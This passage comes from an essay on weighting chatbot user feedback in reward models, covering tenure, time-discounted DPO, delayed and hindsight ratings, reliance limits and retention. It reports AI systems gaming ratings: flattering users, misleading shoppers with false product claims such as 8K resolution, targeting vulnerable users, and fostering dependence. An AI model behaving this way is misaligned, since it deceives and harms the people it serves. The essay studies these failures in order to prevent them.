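An offset for each person is more precise but harder to estimate. Someone who has given a single thumbs-down may be strict or may have received a bad answer. Developers can therefore shrink uncertain offsets towards the average. For example, they could multiply the gap between a person's average rating and the overall average by n / (n + 5), where n is the person's number of ratings. A person who rates one star below average would then get an adjustment of 0.17 stars after one rating and 0.8 stars after 20. Schnabel and colleagues include user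 and item offsets alongside propensity weights in their recommender, so one model can address both rater differences and selection bias.

A person's offset can also drift. If anchor responses suggest that repeat users' ratings have drifted up by 0.3 stars, the developer can subtract 0.3 from their other ratings. If the anchors suggest instead that their tastes have changed, the developer should not adjust the ratings.

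### Reward models that include tenure

When taste changes with experience, the developer can include each rater's experience as an input to the reward model, measured by tenure or number of sessions. The model then learns a separate score for an answer at each level of experience, instead of averaging across new and repeat users.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows what this could achieve. The warmer AIs' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions. If it shrank in a straight line, it was

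11 − 7 × (session − 1) / 19

A developer who considers the warmer AI 6 points worse in other respects would choose it for a user's first 14 sessions and the colder one after that. With a reward model that didn't account for users' experience, the developer would see only the warmer AI's average lead of 7.5 points and choose it for everyone.

But such a model only predicts what people will like at each stage, and the developer still has to decide which prediction to use. It could score answers by each person's own tenure, so that newcomers get warmth and repeat users get less of it. Or it could score every answer as someone with 20 sessions would, to spare newcomers a style they are likely to tire of. Choosing the second option means treating people's later judgement as wiser than what they currently want.

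More data won't settle which of a user's conflicting preferences an assistant should follow, so the developer has to make a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A reward model could represent both of her preferences perfectly and still not show which one the assistant should follow. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematical problem can describe influence that seems harmful or influence that seems desirable, depending on the story attached to it.

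The scores for experienced users also come only from people who kept using the product. If those who disliked the colder style left in the first week, the model's prediction for session 20 reflects only the tastes of those who stayed, and a newcomer given answers based on it may quit before then. To predict how a typical newcomer's taste would change, the developer needs data from people who continue whether or not they enjoy the answers, as in a trial that pays participants to stay.

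### Preferences that change with time

Tastes can also shift for everyone at once, which makes old comparisons misleading whoever submitted them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, address this by letting the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the date t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

They don't try to learn the scores for every date. They estimate only the current ones, at time T, by giving older comparisons less weight:

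loss = −sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from the most recent step has a weight of 1, one from 14 steps earlier has about half that weight, and one from 50 steps earlier has about 8% of it.

Son and colleagues build this into direct preference optimisation (DPO) and call their version non-stationary DPO. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores an answer based on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was.

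To test it, they created datasets in which preferences changed over 100 steps, for instance by gradually replacing American survey opinions with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. When most preferences had reversed shortly before the end, the difference reached 20 percentage points. When nothing had changed, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped, so a model won't necessarily make good use of tenure just because it appears in the input.

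All the changes were artificial, and the language model, Llama-2-7B, is small and old. With real Netflix ratings, Koren found that old ratings should keep their full weight, but his model already had separate terms for gradual and daily shifts. Discounting old feedback is more useful when the old preferences are wrong than when people have merely started rating more generously.

Discounting also requires more data. Son and colleagues prove an upper limit on their method's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while comparable limits for fixed preferences shrink with the square root. To halve the limit, a developer would need 16 times as much data instead of four times.

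Discounting feedback by date doesn't correct for tenure either, because this week's feedback comes from both newcomers and people with years of experience. A developer could instead discount each person's older feedback. *WASP* (2026) offers some support for this, though it tested predictions of people's writing, not their ratings. A language model predicted a person's text best when it had that person's most recent writing as context. Their oldest writing still helped more than a stranger's, giving about half the benefit of recent writing in one dataset but only 7% in the other.

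Several later methods adapt to the individual or to the strength of a preference:

- *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025) trains a recommender to separate liked and disliked items by a larger or smaller margin, depending on how strong and how recent the preference is.
- *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer current preferences from a few examples, without retraining. It also uses how long people take to choose, since this indicates how strongly they prefer an answer.
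- *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) updates a small part of the reward model for each user from a few of their past comparisons. It argues that a single shared model favours the majority.

A reward model fitted to each user avoids some conflicts between feedback from newcomers and repeat users, but during a person's first session it has little data and must rely on other people's feedback. It could also learn to favor flattery for users who reward it.

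Keeping such a model up to date is difficult. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 leading language models could identify a simulated user's current preferences from six months of conversation. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. All 25 chose the user's outdated preference more often than they would have by making random errors. The test was deliberately hard, because it kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history.

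Adding one sentence that stated the change in preferences raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models. A chatbot could therefore occasionally ask people whether their preferences have changed, instead of inferring it.

Not every change in a user's feedback needs correcting. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices twice in every session over three to five sessions. People changed their answers about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to consider fewer factors in later sessions, which could reflect a settled judgement or fatigue.

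A developer could repeat comparisons within a session to estimate how much of the change in people's choices over time is noise. If people reverse 10% of their choices within an hour and 11% after three months, their preferences have changed little. If they instead reverse 25% after three months, their preferences have probably changed, and older comparisons may deserve less weight.

### Asking again when more is known

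Changing the weights of ratings can't remove an error that most raters share, such as approving of an answer before they know whether it worked. Dependence poses a similar problem because it develops after the moment of rating. Developers could respond in four ways, each with a different blind spot:

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed rating | Answers that turn out to be wrong or useless | Harm that takes months to appear |
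| Simulated hindsight | Answers that lead to bad decisions | Consequences that the simulation leaves out |
| Reflective survey | Use that people regret | Dependence that people don't recognise |
| Limit on reliance | Answers that encourage dependence, even if people like them | Encouragement in a form the developer didn't foresee |

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed ratings with a browser extension called BITE. The extension asked people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately, then monitored their Gmail for a message on the same subject. If someone had asked for travel advice, for example, a booking confirmation could prompt the extension to show the conversation again and ask for a new rating.

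Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

The study is too small to show how often this happens. Only trust, of the five qualities tested, changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), and one such result in five tests is weak evidence. Most of the conversations were about homework. Repeated surveys also made at least one participant more sceptical of supportive answers, so delayed ratings may come from people who reflect more than ordinary users do.

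Waiting is also awkward for a company that updates its models quickly. Cursor can release a new model every five hours, so a rating that arrives after 44 hours may be for a version that is eight releases old.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating what happens after the conversation. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features, with a larger language model playing the shopper and simulating the outcome. In ordinary training, the shopper rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the shopper rated it after making a decision and learning whether the product met their needs.

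An immediate rating reflects what a person expects to happen, so the chatbot can raise it by making them too optimistic, for instance by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. A hindsight rating reflects an outcome simulated without using the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight ratings therefore don't reward the chatbot for misleading people, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

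They then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one way or the other:

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 if a person bought something that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. A purchase counted as regretted if the person chose to return it.

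First impressions of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have found no reason to prefer the second. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with actual benefit.

Hindsight gives a first-time user some of the knowledge that a repeat user gains from experience, but only about the outcome of a particular answer. It wouldn't show that a style becomes tiresome after 20 sessions. The study also used an unusually clear outcome, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The effects of relying on a chatbot for emotional support may take months to emerge and are much harder to simulate. Neither this study nor the BITE study measured dependence.

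A reflective survey covers a longer period and could ask whether people are glad they spent so much time with a chatbot, whether they have tried to cut down, and what they would have done with the time instead. The developer should send it to a random sample of everyone who started using the chatbot in a given month, including those who have since stopped. OpenAI has promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which could mean using a survey like this.

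A survey that asks users to judge the past three months can't show which of several hundred answers helped or harmed them, so it is more useful for choosing between models than for scoring answers. The developer could randomly assign each user to one of two models for three months, then compare the two groups' survey responses. But people can be wrong about their own dependence, as Robinson and Berridge's example of cocaine users suggests.

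### A separate limit on reliance

If users approve of answers that foster dependence, better measurement of their approval won't solve the problem. The developer can measure reliance separately and set a limit on it:

maximise average reward, subject to average reliance ≤ c

The reliance score could come from a classifier trained to recognise answers that discourage people from acting for themselves or from seeing friends. Subtracting a penalty from the reward is simpler, but enough approval can outweigh the penalty. If an answer gains 2 points for approval and loses 1.5 for encouraging reliance, training still favours it.

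A limit on the average reliance score can also fail to protect a minority of users. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1, and a chatbot scores 0.9 with the most vulnerable 2% of users and 0.02 with everyone else. Its average is about 0.04, which would satisfy a limit of 0.05. Williams and colleagues found in simulations that a model can learn to target vulnerable users in this way. The limit should therefore apply to each conversation, or at least to vulnerable users as a separate group.

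A strict limit can also do harm. Someone with a disability may use an assistant for every letter they write and benefit from it. A classifier that scores one answer at a time can't distinguish this reliance from harmful dependence, so the developer would have to check its results against surveys and interviews with the people affected.

### Why retention is a poor target

Retention, the share of people who keep using a product, can be a misleading long-term measure, although it seems to avoid the need for a survey. Like other usage signals, it can reward dependence, and it can also penalise a product that people leave because it worked.

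Suppose two versions of a job-search chatbot each have 100 users. Within a month, version A helps 60 of its users get jobs and version B helps 40. If everyone who finds a job leaves and everyone else stays, A retains 40% of its users and B retains 60%, so a developer who trained for retention would choose B. For a companionship chatbot, a retention target could penalise answers that help users make friends.

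Retention is also hard to use as a training signal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Pinterest, where people browse and save images, data on who returns is sparse, arrives late and is hard to attribute to any one recommendation.

Pinterest therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later use. Its researchers studied people who had been active at most one day a week and examined what preceded a rise to at least three. About 4% made this change. Saving images and exploring related ones predicted the rise. Skimming many subjects did too, but not after the researchers adjusted for how many images each person saw. Their model had an AUC of 0.65–0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so much of what brings people back remained unexplained.

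One of the resulting rewards penalised images that people opened and left within a second. Pinterest's overall figures improved, but engagement and retention among "non-core" users trended downwards over a longer period. The researchers found that core users became much more likely to save or click on something after about one second, and non-core users after about half a second. The penalty had therefore counted some visits by interested non-core users as rejections.

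They then used a threshold of one second for core users and half a second for everyone else, and adjusted the penalty's strength. In a month-long test, the number of active users trended upwards in both groups. Time spent rose by 0.46% among core users and 0.24% among others. Because they changed both the thresholds and the penalty's strength, it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by interpreting everyone's behaviour according to the habits of heavy users. An overall improvement can hide harm to lighter users, so the developer should report results for each group separately. But Pinterest still designed its corrected system to increase visits, time spent and activity. The company didn't report whether people were glad of the extra time they spent.

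Retention is more useful as a warning than as a training target. If many people stop using a chatbot just after an update, the developer should find out why, but the drop alone isn't a reason to train the model to bring them back.

### Whose feedback should count

After correcting for missing ratings and scale drift, the developer may still find that first-time and repeat users want different things, and will then have to decide whose preferences to prioritize.

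Weighting people equally prevents a small group from setting a chatbot's style for everyone, and it gives infrequent users more influence. The drawback is that someone who opens the chatbot once a year has as much say as someone who works with it every day and has to live with its faults.

Weighting each user's feedback by their number of conversations, not their number of ratings, gives the most influence to the people the chatbot affects most.

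But weighting by use also rewards a chatbot for getting people who like it to use it more. If a warmer style led the 100 heavy users in the example to double their use and submit 60 comparisons each, the warmer answer's share would rise from 63.1% to 66.1%, although nobody's preference had changed. When heavy use is a sign of dependence, weighting by use would give the most influence to the people who are least able to control their use. Capping each person's weight would limit this effect and is a reasonable compromise between counting every person equally and counting every conversation equally.

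One reason to trust repeat users is that they can notice faults that only show up over many sessions. But they also chose to stay, and their tastes may have adapted to how the system usually responds. In the kidney study, some people's choices also became simpler with repetition, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

Repeat users' ratings deserve extra weight where the developer can show that experience leads to better judgements. The developer could test this by checking whether repeat or first-time users' immediate ratings better predict later outcomes, such as whether code runs or whether the same people stand by their rating a week afterwards. If repeat users' ratings are better predictors, their ratings of correctness should count for more. First-time users' ratings might be the better predictors of whether an explanation is clear to a beginner.

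Matters of taste, such as warmth, have no outcome to check, but the developer can compare the results of several rules for counting feedback before choosing one. If the same answer wins whether the developer counts people or conversations, the choice of rule matters little. In the example, the warmer answer wins under one rule and loses under the other, so the developer should decide openly whom the chatbot is for, or let users choose the style themselves.
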